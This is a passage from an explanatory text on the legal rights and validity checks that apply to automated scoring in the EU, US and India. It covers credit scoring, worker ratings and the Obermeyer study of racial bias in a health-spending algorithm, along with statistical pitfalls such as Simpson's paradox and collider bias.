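The next dispute was about how much a scoring company must tell the person it has scored. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had judged her credit standing insufficient by automated means. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, her credit score was in fact good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", and another court then asked what the company had to do in practice.

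The Court of Justice of the EU answered on 27 February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the customer understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could make sense of it. It might be more useful to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result.

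The Court also limited when a company can cite trade secrets to withhold information. A company that wants to keep something confidential must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. A national law cannot set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

The customer could therefore insist on an explanation good enough to let her challenge the result. If she learned from it that she would have passed had she lived at her address two years longer, she could check the date she moved in. She could also argue that a recent move is weak evidence about whether someone will pay €10 a month, which would have been hard to do before she knew the score relied on it.

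However, this kind of explanation only describes how the model behaves. A longer stay at one address may raise a person's score even though staying there does not cause anyone to pay their bills. The Court did not require Dun & Bradstreet to show that the link between length of stay and payment was sound, or to explain why it existed. The ruling also did not require the phone operator to give the customer the contract.

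### Assumptions, accuracy and explanations in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies earlier, starting with the company that builds the system. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness, screening job applicants, and monitoring and evaluating workers. Under the Act, the company that develops a system is its provider and the organisation that uses it is the deployer. In the complaints department, the software firm is therefore the provider and the employer is the deployer.

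Article 10 governs the data a provider uses to train and test a high-risk system. Under paragraph 2(d), the provider's practices must cover its assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". A provider that treats closed cases as a measure of diligence would have to state that assumption. Other parts of the paragraph require the provider to assess whether the data are suitable, look for biases that could lead to discrimination, and identify gaps that would prevent compliance.

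This rule comes closer than any other EU rule on evaluators to addressing the step from record to claim. Someone who has to write "we assume that workers who close more cases are more diligent" may notice that cases differ in difficulty, and a regulator can ask what supports the assumption. But paragraph 2(d) concerns the formulation of assumptions, and the Act does not specify what evidence would justify one. A provider could also avoid stating the assumption by claiming to measure only "case closure performance" and leaving the manager to infer diligence from it.

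Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's life, and the provider must state that level and the metric in the instructions for use. If the rating software forecasts next quarter's closed cases, the provider can report how accurate those forecasts are. Accurate forecasts would be consistent with either explanation of the worker's results. The article's rule for systems that keep learning after sale is more useful. It requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, for example when a low rating makes a worker's later results worse.

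Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, also requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output correctly. This rule is meant to prevent errors like that of the manager who mistook a low rank for laziness.

Article 86 gives the affected person a right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of a listed high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. She has this right if the deployer relied on the system's output, the decision significantly affects her, and she considers the effect on her health, safety or fundamental rights to be adverse. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 applies even when a human takes the final decision, so it would cover a manager's warning. The worker might learn that her manager relied mainly on her rank, but she would have to use employment law or the GDPR to try to get the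 warning withdrawn.

None of this fully applies yet. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed most of those for stand-alone systems, including credit and hiring software, to 2 December 2027. Negotiators provisionally agreed on the changes on 7 May 2026 (Truth on the Market, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, 2026). Parliament approved them in June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council gave final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

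The Commission's proposed delay covered the part of the Act containing Articles 10, 14 and 15. Article 86 is in a later chapter, but the right it grants depends on the system being classed as high-risk. Anyone who invokes that right before December 2027 can therefore expect an argument about whether it applies yet.

### The proposal to change Article 22

The Commission also proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, which have moved much more slowly. It wanted Article 22 to state that solely automated decisions are allowed when specific conditions are met, and that a company may treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, criticised the proposal for moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

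National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, were reluctant to go that far. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a Council text that appeared to have dropped the change to the structure of Article 22. A May draft, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again described a right not to be subject to automated decisions but kept the Commission's point about contracts. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

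Parliament has not yet settled its position. In June, a joint draft report by two of its committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Duball (2026) reported in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* that final negotiations between the institutions had not begun by 23 November. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, hoped Parliament would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, while Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of Parliament, expected its negotiations to run past February.

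In December 2026, Article 22 therefore still reads as it did when the Court decided *SCHUFA*. The Commission's proposal and the Council's May draft differ on when a company may fully automate a decision, but neither sets a standard of evidence for the system's conclusions.

### Accurate but misleading reports in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on personal data, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulates consumer reporting agencies, which assemble information about people for lenders, insurers, landlords and employers. When an agency prepares a report, it must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" of the information about the person. An agency that took reasonable care is therefore not liable for every mistake in its reports.

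American courts have disagreed about whether a true statement can be inaccurate. On one view, an agency has done its duty if each entry is factually correct, even if the entry is incomplete or gives a false impression. A federal appeals court described this view in *Cahlin* (1991), and some courts applied it. The complaints worker's argument would fail under this view.

In *Sepulvado* (1998), another appeals court took the rival view that an entry is inaccurate if it is plainly wrong or misleading enough that one can expect it to affect credit decisions adversely. A third court adopted much the same test in *Dalton* (2001), a case about a background check for a job. Neither court, however, used the test to find a true entry inaccurate. The Sepulvados lost because the court did not think the entry was misleading enough. The report on Dalton was false because it listed his misdemeanour conviction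 as a felony, a more serious class of crime.

*Saunders* (2008) is a better illustration. A bank made a car loan to Saunders but failed to record it properly, and turned him away when he tried to pay. It later found the loan and demanded late charges, which he refused to pay. The bank then reported the unpaid debt to the credit agencies without mentioning that he disputed it. A jury found for Saunders, and the appeals court upheld the verdict under the part of the Act that covers companies supplying information to agencies. The bank was right that the debt was unpaid, but a lender reading its report would probably have concluded that Saunders was unreliable, when the trouble had started with the bank's own mistake.

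The same problem arose in *Twumasi-Ankrah* (2020), which concerned an evaluation of work. Checkr, a background-check company, told Uber about traffic accidents involving one of its drivers, and Uber stopped using him. The driver said the report misled Uber by omitting that he was not at fault. A lower court dismissed his claim because it found the report technically accurate, but the appeals court revived the claim and adopted the misleading-entry test. Another appeals court, in *Erickson* (2020), also held that a report must be factually correct and not objectively likely to mislead its intended user. The split has therefore narrowed, and technical truth is now a weaker defence than before.

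This doctrine is the nearest thing in American law to a duty of reasonable inference, because it takes account of what a reader will conclude from a true record. It would also fit a rating screen that shows a worker's closed cases and leaves out how hard they were. But courts have set limits to it:

- The reader must be a reasonable one. In *Bibbs* (2022), former students complained that their reports still showed closed loans as 120 days past due. The court rejected the claim because the same reports showed a balance of zero, so that a reasonable reader of the whole report would have understood that the loans were closed.
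- Someone must be able to check the error. In *Mader* (2023), the court required an inaccuracy to be "objectively and readily verifiable", and rejected a claim that turned on an unsettled question of bankruptcy law.

The driver's complaint might meet the requirement in *Mader*, since a police report could settle who caused a collision, but many other complaints would not. No document could settle whether the complaints worker is diligent, so she would do better to argue that the report on her left out the difficulty of her cases, if the company had recorded it.

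She probably could not use the Act, though. It excludes reports that contain only the reporting company's own dealings with the person, and an employer that rates its own staff for its own use is not acting as a consumer reporting agency. The Act also gives people a right to the information in their files, but that right does not cover risk scores or other predictors. A separate provision lets them obtain a credit score and the main factors that lowered it, usually no more than four.

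### Reasons for refusing credit, and scores for job applicants

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, also entitle a rejected applicant to the lender's specific principal reasons for the refusal. The lender can't just tell her that she failed to reach the required score. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored.

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so it may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". The Austrian customer can expect more, since a European company must explain how it used her data. An American applicant who reads "length of residence" can check the date on file and guess that the lender thinks she moved too recently, but the lender doesn't have to tell her why it believes recent movers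 are worse borrowers.

Much of job applicants' legal protection depends on whether a score counts as a consumer report. In January 2026 Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, which sells hiring software, in a California state court. They allege that Eightfold gathers information about applicants and scores them from zero to five on how well they match a job, and that employers discard low-scoring applicants before anyone reads their applications. Eightfold has replied that it relies on information applicants share or its customers provide, and that it doesn't scrape social media.

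The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency and has ignored the duties that come with that status. They do not have to show that the scores were wrong. If Eightfold is such an agency, an employer needs an applicant's permission before obtaining a score, and must give her a copy of the report before rejecting her because of it. She could then dispute the information with Eightfold, which would have to investigate and correct or delete anything inaccurate, incomplete or impossible to verify.

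Even a complete victory would leave it unclear whether an applicant could challenge the score itself. She could show that the software had missed two years of her experience, but she would find it much harder to prove that "two out of five" was inaccurate, because the score is a judgement about how she would do in a job she never got. The "misleading" test might help if the employer would reasonably take the score as a measure of ability when it measures only similarity to past employees, but that would extend the doctrine well beyond entries about debts and accidents.

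Public employees in the United States can sometimes invoke the constitutional right to due process, as teachers in Houston did over ratings they could not check. New York City's hiring-audit law requires employers to compare a tool's results across groups, but this comparison does not show whether an individual applicant's score is justified.

### State rights to question a profile

Some states have begun to give people rights over the result of profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Under Minnesota's privacy law, which took effect in July 2025, when profiling contributes to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, a person may question the result and learn why the profiling led to the decision. Where feasible, they may also learn what they could have done to get a different decision and what they could do to get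 one in future. They can review the data used and, if it was inaccurate, have it corrected and the decision re-evaluated.

The right to question a result includes a re-evaluation only when the data were inaccurate. Someone whose records are accurate can question the result and receive an answer, but the company may leave the decision unchanged without re-evaluating its inference.

Connecticut added similar rights, effective July 2026. Where feasible, people can question the result of an automated decision, learn the reason for it and review the data. They can correct the data and have the decision re-evaluated only if it concerns housing. Connecticut's right of access now also covers inferences, so a company can't withhold a profile just because it inferred the profile itself.

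Neither state's law would help the complaints worker, because both exclude people acting as employees or job applicants. Both also exempt information covered by the Fair Credit Reporting Act, so they do not apply to much of credit scoring. Only the state attorney general can enforce them, so a resident who gets a poor answer can complain but cannot sue under either law.

California's privacy law covers workers and applicants. It defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws to profile someone's characteristics, such as their abilities or attitudes. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people may therefore ask a business for inferences it generated internally. They may also ask the business to correct inaccurate information, although the regulations let it consider whether the information is objective or subjective. A worker in California could argue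 that an inference of "low diligence" is personal information about her and is false. The business could reply that the inference is an opinion, and she would need evidence to rebut that.

### Accuracy in India when data affect a decision

Section 8(3) of India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires an organisation to ensure that personal data are complete, accurate and consistent if it is likely to use them to make a decision that affects the person, or to disclose them to another organisation. The duty covers an employer's file on a worker once the employer is likely to rely on it for a warning or a promotion. It takes effect in May 2027, under the timetable the government announced in November 2025.

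Completeness could matter as much as accuracy. A file that lists the complaints worker's closed cases but omits their difficulty is arguably incomplete for the purpose of judging her. The Act's definition of data also includes opinions, so a recorded rating may be data that the employer must keep accurate. The Act's right to correction covers "misleading" data as well as inaccurate data, so a worker could make the argument that American courts accepted in *Saunders*. These are readings of the text, and no known ruling has yet adopted them.

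The wording is broader than the rights that go with it. The right to correction covers data that the organisation processes with the person's consent, or that she volunteered for a specific purpose. An employer can process data for employment purposes without consent, and its workers may then have no right to correction, though the duty in section 8(3) still applies. The Act does not give people a right to have an automated decision explained or to contest it. The Data Protection Board can fine an organisation that breaks the rules but does not award compensation to the person affected.

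That leaves a gap, which Mukundan and colleagues want to fill using the constitutional right to privacy. Section 8(3) partly supports their argument because it already makes an organisation's duty depend on the decision it intends to make. But it covers only the quality of the data, so a court or legislature would still have to ask whether complete and accurate data support the conclusion.

The table compares the main laws for a subject whose records are accurate.

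| Law | Data | Inference | Reasons | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | Must be accurate | Open to access, but hard to correct as wrong | How the company used the data, for solely automated decisions | Human review and a right to contest solely automated decisions, usually |
| EU: AI Act, mostly from December 2027 | Provider must examine suitability and gaps | Provider must formulate its assumptions about what the data measure | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No right to a new decision |
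| US: federal credit laws | "Maximum possible accuracy" in agencies' reports | True but misleading entries can count as inaccurate | Principal reasons for refusing credit | Dispute with the agency, or a lawsuit |
| US: Minnesota and Connecticut | Open to review and correction | Open to question, outside employment | Why the profiling led to the decision | Re-evaluation only if data were wrong, and in Connecticut only for housing |
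| India, from May 2027 | Must be complete and accurate if likely to affect a decision | Not expressly covered, though data include opinions | No right to an explanation | Correction in some cases, and a complaint to the Board |

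## Stating the claim and checking what the signal measures

Nobody can check the evidence for a claim until someone has written the claim down. A screen that shows "performance: 31 out of 100" leaves the complaints worker's manager free to decide what the number means. Mukundan and colleagues want the institution to specify the inference, the people and setting it covers, the period it refers to and its role in the decision. For the rating software, the entry might read:

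> For staff with at least six months in the complaints department, the rating estimates how many cases each person will close next quarter if the supervisor keeps assigning cases the same way. Managers use it to plan staffing.

A manager who wants to issue warnings needs a second entry, such as "the rating shows how much effort each person made last quarter, and managers use it to decide whom to warn". The accurate forecasts that support the first entry are not evidence for the second.

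The entry also has to define its ordinary words. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Multi-Target Multiplicity* that a lender predicting default must first choose how many months of missed payments count as default. Similarly, an employer predicting whether people will stay must decide whether a dismissal counts as leaving.

### Construct, internal and external validity

Mukundan and colleagues divide the checking of a claim into three tests:

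- Construct validity: does the output measure the property that people take it to measure?
- Internal validity: within the setting studied, does the evidence support the relationship or interpretation that the institution asserts? Researchers usually apply this term to causal studies, but Mukundan and colleagues use it more broadly. Threats to it include confounding and selection.
- External validity: does that support carry over to the people, place, period and working arrangements in which the institution will use the system?

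Medical imaging shows why passing one test doesn't remove the need for another. Software that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina has a good case for construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure, because the disease has a clinical definition and leaves visible signs in the retina. In a 2016 study that Mukundan and colleagues cite, such software agreed closely with ophthalmologists' judgements. That result supports the claim that the software can find the disease in a photograph, but a clinic that wants to use it to decide whom to refer needs further evidence about its own patients and cameras.

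A 2018 study of software for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays found that performance varied between hospitals and that models could use information specific to each hospital. Researchers usually test a model by dividing one data set at random, training on one part and testing on the other. Both parts then contain the same hospital cues, so a model that relies on them can still pass. Testing the model at a hospital that supplied none of the training data is more likely to reveal this problem.

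### Measuring something nobody can observe

Construct validity is the hardest of the three to check when the property is something like diligence. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call such a property an unobservable theoretical construct. An evaluator has to infer the property from observable evidence, using a measurement model, which is a set of assumptions about how the two are related.

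Their simplest example uses income to measure socioeconomic status. If *s* is a person's status, *i* her true income and *î* her recorded income, the model consists of two equations:

s = i and î = i

The first equation assumes that status is nothing more than income, which is wrong for an artist with a large inheritance and few sales. The second assumes that the records measure income accurately. That assumption can be false even when every entry is correct, as it was in Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. The system added up the wages a claimant received in a one-month window. Human Rights Watch described how someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit as a result.

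Jacobs and Wallach first check reliability, which is whether similar inputs produce similar outputs. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model meant to measure teachers' effectiveness. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. To run a basic version of this check on a language model that grades other models' work, an engineer can submit the same answer several times.

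A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. The complaints worker's rating will stay low every quarter as long as she gets the hardest cases. Jacobs and Wallach therefore divide construct validity into seven aspects. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) adopts them for language models used as judges.

| Aspect | What to ask | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | A teacher's score jumps from 6 to 96 |
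| Content | Does the measure cover the whole property and nothing else? | Arrest records miss unreported crimes and include false arrests |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures that someone has already validated? | A teacher scores badly despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
| Discriminant | Is it picking up some other property? | Health spending reflects access to care as well as illness |
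| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that its builders left out of it? | Patients with the same predicted spending differ in health |
| Hypothesis | Do the scores fit what researchers expect of the property? | Students from wealthy families have low incomes but good health, though low status usually goes with poor health |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the scores? | Teachers narrow their lessons to what the test covers |

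None of these checks has a pass mark, and Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree that people must argue for. Some of the checks can also mislead. A score that predicts arrests will probably agree with other scores that predict arrests, because they share the same fault. "Predictive" has a narrower meaning here than in most engineering reports. A forecast of closed cases passes this check as a measure of diligence only if it predicts something besides closed cases that diligent people do, such as following up with customers after a case has closed.

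### Three claims behind one rejection

Mukundan and colleagues extend their retention forecast example by supposing that the employer wants to automatically reject applicants the model predicts will leave within a year. The model has forecast well for people hired under the previous recruitment process, and managers take a low score as a sign of poor diligence. The proposal depends on three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

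The forecast is the easiest claim to support, but the employer still has to say how it treats resignations, dismissals and people whose records end before the year is up. It also has to show that the model works for current applicants, because the model was tested only on people earlier recruiters chose.

The claim about diligence needs different evidence. People also leave jobs for reasons unrelated to diligence, so the employer would need a separate measure of diligence and some reason to think that low scorers do worse on it. Supervisors' ratings are a weak substitute because they partly reflect how managers assign and judge work.

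The employer's third claim, that rejecting low scorers improves recruitment, is about the effect of a policy. The employer could test it with a supervised trial in which the score affects some hiring decisions and not others. It could also compare the score with a validated test of the job's tasks. Mukundan and colleagues note that a randomised trial can show a benefit even if nobody fully understands the model. But it shows a benefit only in the outcome measured. If the employer measured only how long hires stayed, it would not learn whether it had turned away its best applicants.

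In this case, Mukundan and colleagues would require the employer to withdraw the claim about diligence, including from the reason codes attached to rejections and its guidance to managers. They would also not allow automatic rejection until the employer had evidence about its applicants and about the policy. Any later approval would specify the type of job, the population, the outcome, the permitted use of the score and the review procedure. The example is hypothetical, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether their framework improves decisions.

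### Health spending as a measure of health need

A well-documented case of an accurate signal that measures the wrong thing comes from American hospitals. Many run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used product. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

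The researchers obtained the risk scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software calculated each patient's score for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, and its makers had excluded race from the inputs. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

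Unusually, the researchers also had the software's inputs, its objective and the patients' later medical records. They could therefore ask whether Black and white patients with the same score, *R*, went on to have the same average outcome, *Y*:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

With medical spending as *Y*, the two sides were nearly equal. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. An auditor who checked only spending would have found little wrong.

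The result changed when *Y* was health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

The software predicted spending, and the hospital used the prediction as a measure of need. Sicker patients cost more on average, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The more accurately the software predicted spending, the more closely it reproduced this gap. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including barriers such as transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

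To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above a cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase measures the size of the disparity, and a hospital that installed a different model would not necessarily achieve it.

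They then trained three new models in the same way on two-thirds of the data, changing only the target, and tested them on the remaining third. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Target | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
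| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from spending to illness nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the group selected for the programme. But that group accounted for less of the total spending, which is a drawback for a hospital that runs the programme partly to save money.

Doctors corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band of scores would have made it 26.9%. A human reviewer may therefore not make up for a badly chosen target.

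The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it replaced the target with an index that combined predictions of health and spending, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The hospitals' assumption that the sickest patients will benefit most from the programme remained untested. Obermeyer and colleagues recognise that identifying who would benefit is a causal problem, which hospitals turn into a forecasting problem by making this assumption. A better measure of illness corrects the claim about need but doesn't show that the programme works best for the neediest patients.

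### What later studies add

Researchers disagree about whether standard checks would have caught the fault. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the software would have passed a conventional test of construct or predictive validity, because spending reliably measures how much care people use. But Jacobs and Wallach use the same case to show that tests of discriminant and predictive validity expose the fault, since spending varies with access to care and patients with equal predicted spending differ in health.

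Both can be right because they test different claims. Spending measures the use of care well but the need for it poorly. An assessor whose file contains only the words "risk score" could choose either test, so the claim has to be written down before validation.

A badly chosen target also changes which inputs a builder should use. Engineers often give a model every available input, on the theory that extra information can't hurt. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that it can when the model learns to predict a stand-in. Let *Y* be the true outcome, *Y′* the stand-in, *X* the inputs already in the model and *Z* one more input that would enter it linearly. Adding *Z* makes the model worse at predicting *Y* if these two quantities have opposite signs:

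E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] and E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)]

The first measures how *Z* varies with the true outcome among people with the same *X*, and the second how it varies with the stand-in. In the main example, *Y* is future crime, *Y′* is future arrests, *X* is past arrests and *Z* is how heavily the police patrol a neighbourhood. Of two people with the same arrest record, the one in the more heavily patrolled area has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of offences, but is still more likely to be arrested again. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on crime, adding it to the model improves the forecast of arrests and worsens the forecast of crime.

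They found a similar effect in synthetic hospital data released by Obermeyer and colleagues. Two models predicted spending. One used 150 inputs, including past spending and demographic details, while the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year and selected more Black patients.

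The complaints department could make the same mistake. Suppose an engineer adds case difficulty to the model that forecasts closed cases. If two workers closed the same number last quarter, the one with harder cases is probably more skilled but may well close fewer next quarter. Adding difficulty therefore improves the forecast but makes it more misleading to a manager who reads it as a measure of skill. To judge skill, the company should instead use difficulty to compare workers who had similar cases. The rule is hard to apply because nobody can calculate the first covariance without data on the true outcome, so builders often have to defend an assumption about its sign.

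Watson-Daniels and colleagues used the hospital data to ask how many patients' selection depends on decisions a builder could reasonably have made differently. Several models can predict the same target almost equally well yet select different patients. Changing the target, or combining several targets, could change which patients are selected considerably more than choosing among those models. Anyone reviewing an evaluator should therefore spend at least as much time on the choice of target as on the choice of model.

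### What to do when the signal does not fit

An institution whose signal does not support its claim can narrow the claim, change the target, combine several measures or stop using the score.

Narrowing the claim is the easiest remedy. The company keeps its forecast of closed cases, removes "low diligence" from the screen and uses the rating only to plan staffing. Mukundan and colleagues warn that a restriction recorded only in technical documents may have little effect, so the company also has to change the interface and its instructions to managers. Narrowing has failed if people continue to act on the old claim. The company can check by asking managers what a low rating means and seeing whether they still give warnings based on the ranking.

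Changing the target makes sense when a claim is worth making but rests on the wrong measure. For instance, *Charlson comorbidity health analytics* (Charlson, Wells and Hollenberg, 2026) uses a weighted sum of 38 chronic conditions to find high-risk patients. Testing a new target can take little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compares three possible targets for the hospital software using 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. When the true outcome is hard to collect, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting it for a small group and using that group to check the model.

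The reason for changing a target matters because switching to one that is easier to predict can raise a model's accuracy while moving it further from the claim. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, 2025) reports interviews with 15 data scientists in education and healthcare, who weighed a target's validity against its simplicity, predictability, how well it would transfer elsewhere and the resources it needed. They sometimes swapped one target for another because the first was hard to predict.

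A new target has failed if people with the same score still differ on an independent measure of the property. Obermeyer and colleagues made this comparison. The independent measure should come from a different source. A count of diagnoses can understate illness among people with poor access to care, because they must see a doctor to be diagnosed. Other health records have similar gaps. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, for example, describes family medical histories that were under-recorded to different degrees for different racial groups. Blood tests given to a random sample of patients would be a better check.

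Combining measures makes sense when no single one covers the property, as with the manufacturer's index of health and spending. A company might combine closed cases, customers' later complaints and a colleague's review of a sample of files. It then has to justify the weights, because they determine what the index represents. Mukundan and colleagues point out that statistical fit is not enough to choose them. One sign of failure is that many people cross the cut-off when the company tries equally defensible weights. Another is that every component shares a fault. Hard cases lower the number of closed cases, speed and customer ratings, so averaging these three measures would leave the complaints worker near the bottom.

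Stopping is the right choice when nobody can give the claim a defensible meaning, or when the evidence contradicts it and no narrower use would be worthwhile. If the institution has already acted on a contradicted claim, Mukundan and colleagues would also have it reconsider past decisions. The company would have to review warnings that relied on the ranking and remove "low diligence" from personnel files. Stopping has failed if people go on to draw the same inference in another way, for example when managers start counting closed cases in their own spreadsheet. It has also failed if the replacement does worse, so a hospital that gives up its software should check whether doctors working without it find as many of the sickest patients.

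## Separating a person's own contribution from other causes

A company that measures the right thing still has to work out how much of each result came from the person who did the work. Suppose the complaints department counts a case as resolved when the customer accepts the outcome, and everyone agrees on this measure. Last quarter, the complaints worker (A) and one of her colleagues (B) each handled 100 cases. The supervisor had marked each case as easy or hard before assigning it.

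| | Easy cases resolved | Hard cases resolved | All cases resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | 18 of 20 (90%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 58 of 100 (58%) |
| Worker B | 68 of 80 (85%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 76 of 100 (76%) |

B looks much better overall, yet A resolved a larger share of both the easy cases and the hard ones. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arises here because most of A's cases were hard and most of B's were easy.

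A fairer comparison gives both workers the same mix of easy and hard cases. With equal numbers of each, A would score (90 + 50) / 2 = 70% and B would score (85 + 40) / 2 = 62.5%. A would also be ahead with any other shared mix, by between 5 and 10 points.

But A's lead of 7.5 points could easily be luck, because it depends heavily on B's 20 hard cases and A's 20 easy ones. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, comes from adding up the uncertainty in the four rates:

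SE² = ¼ × (0.9×0.1/20 + 0.5×0.5/80 + 0.85×0.15/80 + 0.4×0.6/20) ≈ 0.0053

The square root, which is the standard error, is about 0.07, or 7 points, so the gap is about as large as its standard error. A 95% confidence interval runs from B being 7 points better to A being 22 points better. The evidence supports concluding that the records show no difference between the workers, which is weaker than saying that they are equally good. If the same rates held over four times as many cases, A's lead would be just over twice its standard error.

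The raw comparison would pass a test of statistical significance more easily. B's lead of 18 points has a standard error of 6.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. A manager who checked only for significance would therefore trust the misleading figure and dismiss the fairer one.

### How much the caseload explains

The omitted-variable formula from the admissions example shows where the 18 points came from. In that example, an analyst who ignored school quality overestimated how much test scores mattered. Here the variable of interest is which worker handled the case, and the omitted variable is whether the case was hard:

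apparent difference = difference between workers + effect of a hard case × difference in the share of hard cases

−18 = 7.5 + (−42.5 × 0.6)

A hard case lowered the chance of success by 40 points for A and 45 for B, an average of 42.5. Hard cases made up 80% of A's work and 20% of B's, a difference of 0.6. A's harder caseload therefore lowered her success rate by 25.5 points relative to B's (0.6 × 42.5), which more than cancelled out her lead of 7.5 points.

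The formula also helps an engineer decide which missing variables matter. A missing variable distorts the comparison only if it affects the result and differs between the people compared. If the supervisor had divided the hard cases equally, leaving difficulty out would not have biased the comparison. Even if the company can't measure difficulty, it may know that A gets more of the hard cases. It can then infer that leaving difficulty out makes her look worse than she is, though not by how much.

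The adjustment relies on the supervisor's labels. If A also gets the worst of the hard cases, the adjusted figures still understate her performance. If the supervisor had labelled the cases afterwards and tended to call the unresolved ones hard, the adjustment would excuse failures that were the workers' own fault.

### When adjusting makes the comparison worse

Mukundan and colleagues warn against having the software adjust for everything in the file, because adjusting for a common effect of two causes can create bias.

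Suppose half of all customers are calm and half are angry. When a careful worker handles their cases, none of the calm customers and half of the angry ones ask for a manager. When a careless worker handles them, half of the calm customers and all of the angry ones ask. Of the cases that reach a manager, the company settles 90% of those from calm customers and 30% of those from angry ones, regardless of who handled them first.

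If the software compares only the cases that reached a manager, all of the careful worker's customers in the comparison are angry, so her settlement rate is 30%. A third of the careless worker's customers are calm, so her rate is 50%. The careless worker looks better because she upset calm customers whose complaints were easy to settle. The comparison is misleading because it holds constant whether a case reached a manager, which her own conduct influenced.

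A working rule is to adjust for things that were already fixed when the worker received the case, such as its type or the customer's past complaints. Adjusting for what happened later needs a separate justification. The rule can fail because something fixed earlier can also be a common effect of other causes, so someone who knows the work has to check the factors chosen for adjustment.

Selection can cause the same error before anyone analyses the data. Suppose half of all applicants do well on a test, half have strong references, and the two are unrelated. If an employer hires everyone who does well on at least one, every hire with weak references will have done well on the test, compared with only half of those with strong references. An analyst who sees only employees' records would conclude that strong references are a sign of low ability, although no such pattern exists among the applicants.

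An employer can calculate how much the missing outcomes of rejected applicants matter. Suppose it hires 60 of 100 applicants and 45 of those hired succeed. The success rate for all 100 could be as low as 45%, if every rejected applicant would have failed, or as high as 85%, if every one would have succeeded. The employer can narrow that range only by making an assumption about the rejected applicants or getting evidence about some of them.

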